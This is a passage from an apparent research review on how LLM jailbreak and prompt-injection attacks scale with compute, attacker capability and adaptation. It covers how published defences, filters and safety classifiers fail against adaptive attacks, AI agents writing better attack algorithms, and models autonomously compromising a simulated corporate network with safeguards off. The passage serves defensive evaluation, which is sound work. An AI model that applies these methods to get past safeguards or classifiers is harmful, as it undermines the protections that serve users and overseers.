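The odds curve approaches 100 per cent whenever a is positive, so anyone who extends it will conclude that an attacker with enough computation always wins. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, instead fitted a curve that can level off earlier. They measured four kinds of jailbreak on a single scale of computation: optimising the text directly, having a model refine its own prompts, sampling many versions and selecting among them, and evolving prompts with a genetic algorithm. Their curve, a saturating exponential, can be written as:

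success = S × (1 − e^(−compute/c))

S is the ceiling on success, and c sets how quickly success approaches it. Prompting attacks generally achieved the most for a given amount of compute. Misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other kinds of harmful output.

A tester cannot estimate the ceiling, S, from the early part of such a curve. While compute is small, success is close to S × compute/c, so the data determine only the ratio of S to c. If two attacks have the same ratio but ceilings of 40 and 90 per cent, the second will have reached 4.9 per cent when the first has reached 4.7, a difference too small to detect in a test with a few hundred requests. With 100 times as much compute, they reach 40 and 90 per cent.

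The choice of curve can matter as much as the data. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 per cent of targets with one unit of computation and on 30 per cent with ten. The odds curve, the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to repeated attempts, and the saturating exponential can all pass exactly through both points, but they give very different forecasts:

| Curve | Forecast at 100 units | Forecast at 1,000 units |
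|---|---|---|
| Odds curve | 62% | 86% |
| Power law for repeated attempts | 53% | 72% |
| Saturating exponential | 31% | 31% |

More measurements would help to choose between the curves, but only if they extended far enough to show whether success was levelling off.

A ceiling also applies only to one method of attack. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Terra. When they trained it directly against Terra, it never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. When they trained the same small model against two weaker OpenAI models before moving on to Terra, it succeeded on 45 per cent of test cases within ten attempts. A curve based only on direct training would have stayed at zero.

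### Whose budget, and which costs

Comparisons between attacks are misleading if one attack gets a larger budget, as in the test on Llama 2 that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) gave 11 jailbreak methods the same limit on queries to the target model. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, in which one model refines prompts for another, succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests within five queries, while Best-of-N, which makes random changes to prompts, succeeded on 43.5 per cent. Within 100 queries, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0 per cent to TAP's 91.5. The ranking also depended on the target model. Against GPT-4o, TAP was still ahead at 100 queries, with 85.0 per cent to 54.5 for Best-of-N.

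Complicated methods often did no better than simple ones. A single ready-made template succeeded on 62 per cent of requests against Llama 3.1 8B with one query each. ReNeLLM, which uses another model to rewrite requests, averaged 98.7 per cent success across five target models with about four queries per request. But it called the rewriting model many times before each query, so its advantage would shrink if those calls counted towards the attacker's compute.

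He and colleagues count queries because outsiders cannot calculate the computation a closed model uses, and because a provider may notice repeated queries and suspend the account. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count computation instead, since one step of a gradient-guided attack can take far more work than one use of a template. The table gives the average computation, in trillions of operations per request, needed to break half the requests in HarmBench:

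| Attack | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

A tester who used only GCG would conclude that the largest model took 20 times as much compute to break as the smallest. But an attacker could use templates instead, and the compute needed for those rose less than threefold. Most of the 20-fold rise comes from model size, since the largest model has 14 times as many parameters and each GCG step takes correspondingly more compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues also stopped every attack after ten steps, which is very few for GCG.

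More training by the defender did not always help. Tulu 3, an open model, was most robust after the first of three stages of further training, when template attacks succeeded on 50 per cent of requests within ten steps. After the last stage, they succeeded on 90 per cent. In a small Qwen3 model, extra safety training lowered the success rate of attacks that rewrote prompts from 98 to 75 per cent, but raised that of GCG from 36 to 67 per cent.

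### Longer reasoning as a defence

A defender can also use more compute when the model answers. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before replying, and a developer can let them continue for longer, much as a Go program can search more positions. Adversarial training uses compute once, but longer reasoning uses more on every query, including those from honest users, unless the developer reserves it for risky ones.

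*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a math problem while ignoring a marked passage controlled by the attacker. Longer examples in that passage made the attack more successful, but for any fixed length, success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

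Longer reasoning did not help much when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker with up to 25 attempts at each harmful request consistently succeeded at every level of reasoning, often by removing any sign of harmful intent. Some of the answers may not have broken the model's rules, and Zaremba and colleagues attribute part of the result to the grader. Thinking longer can help a model apply its rules more carefully when they are clear, but it doesn't settle what an ambiguous rule allows.

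An attacker can also interfere with the model's reasoning. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which left it easier to attack, though o1-preview resisted better. Very long reasoning was also associated with successful attacks. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, but harder cases might cause both the long reasoning and the successful attacks.

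The gains were smaller against people. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle settings. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models. When the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35 per cent of injected instructions to ignoring about 75 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. If the attacker could read the reasoning, longer reasoning reduced robustness, because each extra token was another chance to reveal a secret or write something harmful. When anything unsafe in the reasoning counted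 as a failure, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to injections fell from about 90 per cent to below 20. Visible reasoning matters more for secrets than for injections, because an attacker who injects instructions mainly wants to change what the model finally does.

Developers can also use extra compute to generate several answers and take a majority vote. *SecInfer* (2025) reports that existing methods of this kind give only limited protection against prompt injection. Voting removes errors that differ from answer to answer, but an injection pushes all the answers towards the same error.

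Tests on newer models give mixed results. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open GPT-oss models on harmful requests that they had to piece together from long texts. Safe responses rose from 27.0 per cent at low reasoning effort to 64.6 at medium and 80.4 at high, although moving from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tested another jailbreak on several families of models. More reasoning helped GPT-5 and GPT-oss, and the larger GPT-oss model resisted every attack at high effort, but more reasoning had inconsistent or harmful effects on several other leading models.

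Prompt injection tests on two models from 2026 show little benefit from more reasoning by the defender. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, says that with safeguards on, attacks on the model's browser agent succeeded on 0.5 per cent of attempts with reasoning on and on none with reasoning off. That difference is too small to show that reasoning did harm. Yin and colleagues found that their trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra on 19.4 per cent of attempts at low reasoning effort, 18.3 per cent at medium and 17.6 per cent at high. An attacker could offset the move from low to high effort by making about 10 per cent more attempts.

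## Why do defences that stop known attacks fail against attackers who adapt?

A developer can add a defence to a language model, run a standard set of attacks and find that almost none succeed. That result covers only the attacks in the set. Nasr and colleagues took twelve published defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods adapted to it. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded on more than 90 per cent of targets.

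### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text to help the model tell the user's instructions from outside material, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds wording that a program has tuned against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers trains the model on examples of jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it on examples of prompt injection. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that flag suspicious text. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a secret. MELON runs the agent a second time on a hidden dummy task. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the outside material probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm.

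Every attack repeated the same cycle of proposing text, scoring the result, and using the best attempts to write the next ones. The researchers tried a gradient method, GCG, only on RPO. They also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on the scores of its own attempts. In the search method, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded each result from 1 to 10. More than 500 people went through the cycle by hand in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

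Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded on every harmful request against Circuit Breakers and on 98 per cent against RPO. Circuit Breakers had limited random rewording to a 52 per cent success rate on a small Llama model.

For prompt injection, the researchers used 80 targets from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests in which an agent works with email, calendars and similar tools. The static attack was a single ready-made template, and the adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per target. Each cell gives the share of targets on which the static attack succeeded, then the share for the adaptive search. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, so it has its own column.

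| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, then 100% | 0%, then 75% | 5%, then 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28%, then 99% | 0%, then 47% | 1%, then 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21%, then 95% | 0%, then 69% | 4%, then 99% |
| PromptGuard | 26%, then 94% | 0%, then 75% | 4%, then 95% |
| PIGuard | 0%, then 71% | 0%, then 49% | 0%, then 64% |
| MELON | 0%, then 89% | 0%, then 71% | 0%, then 84% |

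MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a static rate of 2 per cent, close to the 5 per cent here.

Some of the static rates were low mostly for reasons other than the added defence. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so the other zeros in that column don't show whether the defences work. Spotlighting's 1 per cent was measured on MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the template. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate by only two percentage points.

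Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on instructions do not make a model more robust. That seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75 to 47 per cent, although results varied considerably between runs of the search. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it also blocked useful text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of users' tasks the agent completed fell from 74 per cent without a defence to 39 per cent with PIGuard.

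### The same mistake with images

Defences for image classifiers had already failed in the same way. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting doctored images. A year later, they and Anish Athalye broke more defences that had looked robust against fixed attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that a 2020 study broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Even a test described as adaptive may therefore use a weak attack.

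Nobody had an attack algorithm for text as dependable as those for images, so many testers went back to using lists of old jailbreaks, or ran general-purpose attacks with little compute and without adapting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how image researchers tested defences a decade earlier.

Old attacks are a poor sample of future ones. Developers often train or tune a defence on published attacks, so a good score on similar attacks may show only that it handles familiar examples. That is still valuable in most uses of machine learning, where most future cases resemble the familiar ones, but an attacker can choose a case that the developer left out. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also attributes such failures to training examples that cover too few attack strategies. In its tests on 40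 especially vulnerable cases, static attacks rarely succeeded against defences including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time.

Adversarial training gave image models real robustness only when developers kept generating new attacks against the current model as it learned. OpenAI's GPT-Red brings this approach to language models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *GPT-Red* that the attacker has so far had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several conversation turns.

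### How much of the gap comes from adapting?

Adaptive tests usually combine newer attacks than static tests, more attempts, and an attacker who learns from the results. Two experiments from November 2026 help separate the effects of these three changes.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use websites on a person's behalf. They placed pop-ups on copies of ten real sites. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary notice, and only the page's code revealed where its button led. An attack succeeded if the agent typed into a fake sign-in page, granted a permission or requested a malicious file. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up.

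One type of agent saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. Adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92 per cent of runs against both types, averaged over ten defences for the first and eleven for the second. But the unrevised pop-ups had already succeeded in about 78 per cent of runs against the first type and 81 per cent against the second. The next table gives success rates per run against the second type, both for these attacks and for an older set of pop-ups that stated the malicious request openly.

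| Defence | Older, explicit pop-ups | New pop-ups, unrevised | New pop-ups, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | Not applicable |
| WARD, smaller version | 0% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD, larger version | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |

Both versions of WARD, a detector trained to recognise malicious pages, failed on the new pop-ups before anyone had adapted them, so a static test with unfamiliar attacks would have exposed that weakness. The older pop-ups were also harder to complete because many required several steps, so they succeeded only 35.1 per cent of the time even without a defence.

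SnapGuard needed an adaptive test. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the screenshot's visual complexity, and pages with plain borders happened to fall below its threshold. It had therefore blocked most of the new pop-ups without recognising the deception in them, and an attacker could change the background.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the larger WARD detector on their attack pages. It blocked all of the unrevised attacks but raised false alarms on 77 per cent of harmless pop-ups, up from 1 per cent. They do not report testing the retrained detector against a new adaptive attack, the kind of test that retrained Go programs had failed.

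The other experiment shows how much an attacker gains just by trying again. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested a defence that marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and has the same model check its answer in a fresh context before releasing it. They used 300 harmful requests, first with one fixed prompt each and then with an attacking model that could make ten attempts. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

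| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, they also hid the model's replies from the attacker, which learned only that each attempt had failed. Against the layered defence, the fixed prompts succeeded on 11 requests, the attacker without replies on 41, and the attacker with replies on 48. The difference between 41 and 48 could be chance. Most of the increase over the fixed prompts therefore came from retrying with new wording, and much less, if any, from studying the defence.

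Across 21 scenarios in Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacks succeeded in 0 to 1 per cent of cases when only the first attempt counted, and in 8.3 to 19.0 per cent over 15 rounds. Repetition may also explain much of this gap, since 15 independent attempts with a 1 per cent chance each would succeed at least once about 14 per cent of the time.

A static test can still be a poor guide to which defence to choose. On Llama, the reminder and Spotlighting looked equally good against fixed prompts, but after ten attempts Spotlighting had failed on nearly twice as many requests as the reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can more easily get a model to stop treating text as data than get it to ignore a plain safety rule.

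The layered defence did best on both models, mainly because of the check on the answer. The checking model does not see the attacker's message, so the attacker has less opportunity to influence it. The check depends on the model's ability to recognise harm, which may be why the defence did much worse on Qwen. The defence also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a test of safe questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama.

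### Was the test fair to the defences?

Nasr and colleagues count a defence as broken even if the attack takes days on graphics processors, which many attackers could not afford. Their search attack appears to need much less computation. When it succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. They give no comparable figures for reinforcement learning, which may have needed far more computation. Bayoumi and colleagues completed eight full sets of attacks in about 165 hours, or about four minutes per request, mostly on one consumer graphics card.

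The objection about information is stronger. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. The contest partly answers this objection, because participants did not know which defences they faced and still produced hundreds of successful attacks. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which an outsider usually cannot. Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded on 76 per cent of targets without any information about the defence and on 95 per cent with a description of how MELON worked.

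Ma and colleagues also object that people helped to create many of the attacks, which makes the study hard to repeat or extend. They built a fully automatic attacker that uses fewer resources and learns only how often an injection succeeds. It writes just six new injections for each goal, and each must work across several user requests. Against PIGuard, it raised the success rate from 0 to 28.0 per cent on GPT-4o mini, but only to 4.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These gaps between static and adaptive results are much smaller than the 71 points Nasr and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and tasks also differ, so the attacker's resources and information may not explain the whole difference.

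How far this result extends depends most on which defences Nasr and colleagues tested. All twelve failed, and most of them depend on a model recognising or ignoring hostile text. They left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have failed on most of the chosen targets. They argue that such systems suit only some tasks. The study therefore does not show that every kind of defence fails.

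Ma and colleagues tested systems that limit what an agent may do. CaMeL and ROPE, which track where information came from, and Progent, which restricts the agent's tools, largely withstood the attacks. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate most on four of the five models, while ROPE and Progent lowered it by at most seven percentage points. Filters did worst when the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, where an injected task can look just like a real one. On GPT-4o mini, attacks got past PIGuard in 54 per cent of those cases, compared with 17 per cent when the user spelled out the task.

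*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a simple output check in the application's own code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is better suited to a secret that the developer can specify in advance than to harmful advice, which a model can word in countless ways.

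### People and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69 per cent of the combinations within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded on each of the 29.

This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination while the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed, and in the contest's results for GPT-5 Mini, no more than 1.4 per cent succeeded against any defence. The group was effective because it made many varied attempts and included a few very skilled people.

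A larger contest gave similar results. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 272,000 attack attempts by 464 people on 13 leading models in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that by autumn 2026, attacks from that contest succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They take this as a sign that human red-teaming may be running out of attacks that work. But replaying old attacks is closer to a static test, and people attacking the new models directly might succeed more often.

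Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an automated attacker from 16 agents that share notes and copy one another's best attempts. With up to 320 queries, it succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, and in 99 against each of three recent open-weight models. The attacker tried to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, which a model may resist less than obviously dangerous ones. The researchers had also turned off Google's safeguards outside the Gemini models.

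They also tested a version of the attacker on Gemini 3.6 Flash with those safeguards on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios. It succeeded in only six within 25 queries, and an older published attack succeeded in two. Neither result rules out a better attack, and the small query budget makes the first result especially hard to interpret.

Some automated attacks fail because they never find a partial success to build on. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes automated prompt injection as an underdeveloped field. *RAISED* (2026), which trains a model to resist prompt injection, tried to test its defence with an attacker that learns by reinforcement. Against most of the models and defences tried, the attacker never earned any reward. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static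 attacks. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues used against Data Sentinel also scored poorly at first. Midway through training, it found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that broke the defence.

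## Does a more capable attacker find flaws that weaker ones miss?

When an automated attack fails, it may have had too few attempts, or the model running it may not have been capable enough. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how much the attacking model matters. They set language models of very different ability against one another in more than 600 pairs and gave them all about the same number of attempts.

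### The capability-gap curve

The attackers were 22 open models that the researchers had retrained not to refuse the task. The 29 victims included leading closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker tried to get its victim to answer 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, using four published methods with up to 25 attempts each. The success rate for an attacker-victim pair is the share of requests the victim answered under whichever method worked best.

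Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to psychology. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. Victims with higher scores were harder to break. The best success rate against a victim declined gradually as the victim's score approached 62 per cent, the top attacker's score, and fell quickly beyond that.

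They then fitted a curve for each victim. Like Howe and colleagues' curve for compute, it uses odds, so an exam score of 80 per cent becomes 4 (80 divided by 20). The median curve can be written as:

success rate / (1 − success rate) = 0.45 × (attacker's odds / victim's odds)^1.73

If attacker and victim have the same score, the ratio is 1 and the success rate is 31 per cent. Each doubling of the ratio multiplies the odds of success by 3.3. The table gives the share of requests that the curve predicts an attacker will break:

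| Attacker's exam score | Victim scoring 60% | Victim scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 2% |
| 60% | 31% | 8% |
| 80% | 71% | 31% |
| 90% | 91% | 65% |

Each column shows how a released model fares as better attackers appear. The victim scoring 60 per cent goes from resisting most attacks to failing against most of them, although it has not changed. No attacker in the experiment scored above 62 per cent, so the last two rows assume that the same ratios would matter at higher scores.

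Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. Such releases could be frequent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

In one test, the curve fitted to victims from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results against newer closed models that were not used in the fit. However, the closed models all scored higher than every attacker, so the test covered only the part of the curve where attacks usually fail.

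Three Llama 2 models and the smallest Llama 3 model resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this came from unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

The stronger attackers seem to have been better at writing persuasive prompts. Their success correlated more closely with exam scores in social sciences such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering. Each attack also used a model to judge the victim's replies. A better judge helped pick out the most promising prompt but made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted.

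Panfilov and colleagues extend the curve to people by treating a person as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8 per cent. They forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a person who discovers a trick can reuse it on other requests, which the four methods do not do. A large group of people also outdid an automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

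All four methods use ordinary language and need no access to the victim's internals. The curve therefore does not cover gradient attacks such as GCG, large numbers of random changes, or attackers trained for the purpose.

### Ability and optimisation

The Go adversary does not fit this pattern. Amateurs can beat it, so a curve based on general playing strength would predict that it almost never beats KataGo.

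The two results are compatible because the attackers had very different opportunities to learn about their victims. A language model with 25 attempts has to rely mainly on what it can already do. The Go adversary had about a million training games to adapt to KataGo. Such optimisation can make up for a lack of general ability if the victim stays the same, attempts take few resources, and the attacker can learn from the results how to improve.

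Experiments in Go suggest that general skill helps more with exploiting a flaw than with finding one. Starting from a far stronger player did not help Tseng and colleagues' adversary find a flaw. But general skill probably helped Pelrine use the ring trap against Leela Zero far more successfully than the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo.

Panfilov and colleagues similarly report that language models trained to jailbreak one victim often do poorly against newer ones. They also acknowledge that their curve could miss a weak model that had become a strong attacker through training. Yin and colleagues' small prompt-injection model is a likely example, although it learned nothing until they trained it on weaker victims. A general-purpose attacker's low success rate against a victim is therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker optimised for that victim would do.

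### AI agents that improve attack algorithms

A capable attacker can also improve the optimisation itself. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents a library of 33 existing attack algorithms, their results, and a program for testing new ones. The agents wrote algorithms that search for jailbreaks, tested each one, and used the results to design the next. The attacks were white-box, so the algorithms could use the victim model's internal calculations.

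The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe for other systems. Claude Opus 4.6 spent 100 rounds developing attack algorithms on a single harmful query. The researchers tested the algorithms on 40 queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics that Claude had not seen. The best existing algorithm succeeded on 47.5 per cent of them, and the best new one on 80 per cent. A separate run reached 75 per cent with a quite different algorithm, so the improvement did not depend on one lucky discovery.

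The existing algorithms had done better than the new ones on the development query but carried over less well to the other queries. An attack counted as successful if the filter labelled a harmful message as safe. To get harmful help, an attacker would still have to jailbreak the model behind the filter.

The second experiment tested whether such algorithms would transfer. The agent developed them on three unrelated models, using the meaningless task of making a model produce random tokens. The researchers then used them for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best new algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing one, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82 per cent. MetaSecAlign had already failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search, but here the agent had improved the attack without seeing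 the target model or the prompt-injection task.

Most of the progress came from combining and adjusting parts of existing algorithms, and *Claudini* describes new ideas as rare. The agents did much worse without the full library. But the agents got far more out of the old methods than a standard tuning program did. The program had 100 trials on each of 25 algorithms, and the agent beat the program's best result by the sixth experiment.

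This is a problem for any test that uses only today's attacks. A developer who tried all 33 existing algorithms on the safeguard model, a thorough test by ordinary standards, would have concluded that the best attack worked slightly less than half the time. A better algorithm worked four times in five with the same compute per attack. *Claudini* argues that testers should, at a minimum, run such agents against every new defence.

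That would be a clear improvement, especially for developers, who already have access to their own models' internals. It would still leave out whatever better agents might find later. Results already depend on the agent. With the same library, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the error that the algorithms minimise to 0.12, while GPT-5.5 reached only 1.06.

### From no successes to success every time

The clearest recent example of a sudden rise comes from an attack on a computer network, not on an AI model. It is evidence of how much an attacker's ability can matter, but it does not show that AI models fail in the same way.

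In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), three OpenAI models tried, without human help, to take over Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attacks, and this one represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak route planted for models to find, but Zero Energy did not.

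| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs appear in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

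The conditions favoured the attackers in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. One Windows security feature was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. The models started without login details, but a configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

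These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies. They matter less for comparing the models, unless the configuration mistake opened a route that only the Astra models could use.

The underlying change in success rate may have been smaller than a jump from 0 to 100 per cent. Even 12 failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22 per cent, and 12 successes in a row with a rate as low as about 78 per cent. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI had found in other tests that raising the compute limit changes which tasks a model can solve, so a success rate of zero may partly reflect that limit.

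A modest improvement in ability can produce a large jump when an attack has many steps. One of AISI's earlier ranges, The Last Ones, has 32. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of getting past each step, and a single failure ends the attack:

| Chance of getting past each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

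An attacker that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time would fail all 12 runs about two times in three. At 99.9 per cent, it would usually complete all 12. Real attacks allow more room for error, because a model can retry a step or look for another route, but steady gains in per-step reliability can still look like a sudden breakthrough.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some support to this explanation. On individual hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate was 94 per cent for simulated network attacks and 85 per cent for finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra's was 100 per cent for both. The two models were almost equal at evading detection, at 51 and 52 per cent. These differences are small compared with the one on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, so beating Zero Energy does not mean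 it can break into any well-defended network.

### What a weaker attacker's zero can hide

A tester who had only GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen the network survive every attack. Zero successes would not have shown whether the model was far from succeeding or usually got stuck near the end. Even AISI, which knew the range and the models well, was surprised. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

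The capability-gap curve rises more smoothly, partly because each result averages 50 requests of varying difficulty, whereas Zero Energy is a single target. Even so, an attacker that succeeds on none of the 50 requests could have a true success rate of almost 6 per cent. If that attacker scored 50 per cent on the exam, the curve's slope implies that a successor scoring 80 per cent would succeed on about 40 per cent of the requests against the same victim.

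Testers can get more warning by recording how far each failed attack went. AISI does this on The Last Ones by counting the steps a model completes, so a model that reaches step 30 scores higher than one that stops at step 3. Progress is harder to score on a network like Zero Energy, because its designers did not plant a route and so could not list the steps in advance.

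## How far can safeguards keep a flaw from being used?

Developers can't find every flaw in a model before they release it, so they try to make the remaining flaws hard to exploit. They train models to refuse harmful requests, run separate filters over users' messages and the model's answers, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and repair weaknesses as they learn of them. These safeguards can help even while the underlying flaw is still there, because an attacker who would need weeks of expert work to use it may give up or look for an easier target.

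### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests in which the institute's staff posed as attackers. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information with about the same accuracy as a similarly capable model without safeguards would.

Some systems had become much harder to break, however. AISI compared two that came out six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older one in ten minutes with an already public attack. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

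That factor of 40 is rough, because it comes from one successful search on each of two systems. It also comes from one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month about AISI's work, Davies described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

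Companies often build extra monitoring for only one kind of misuse, which leaves the rest less protected. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to block without annoying honest users.

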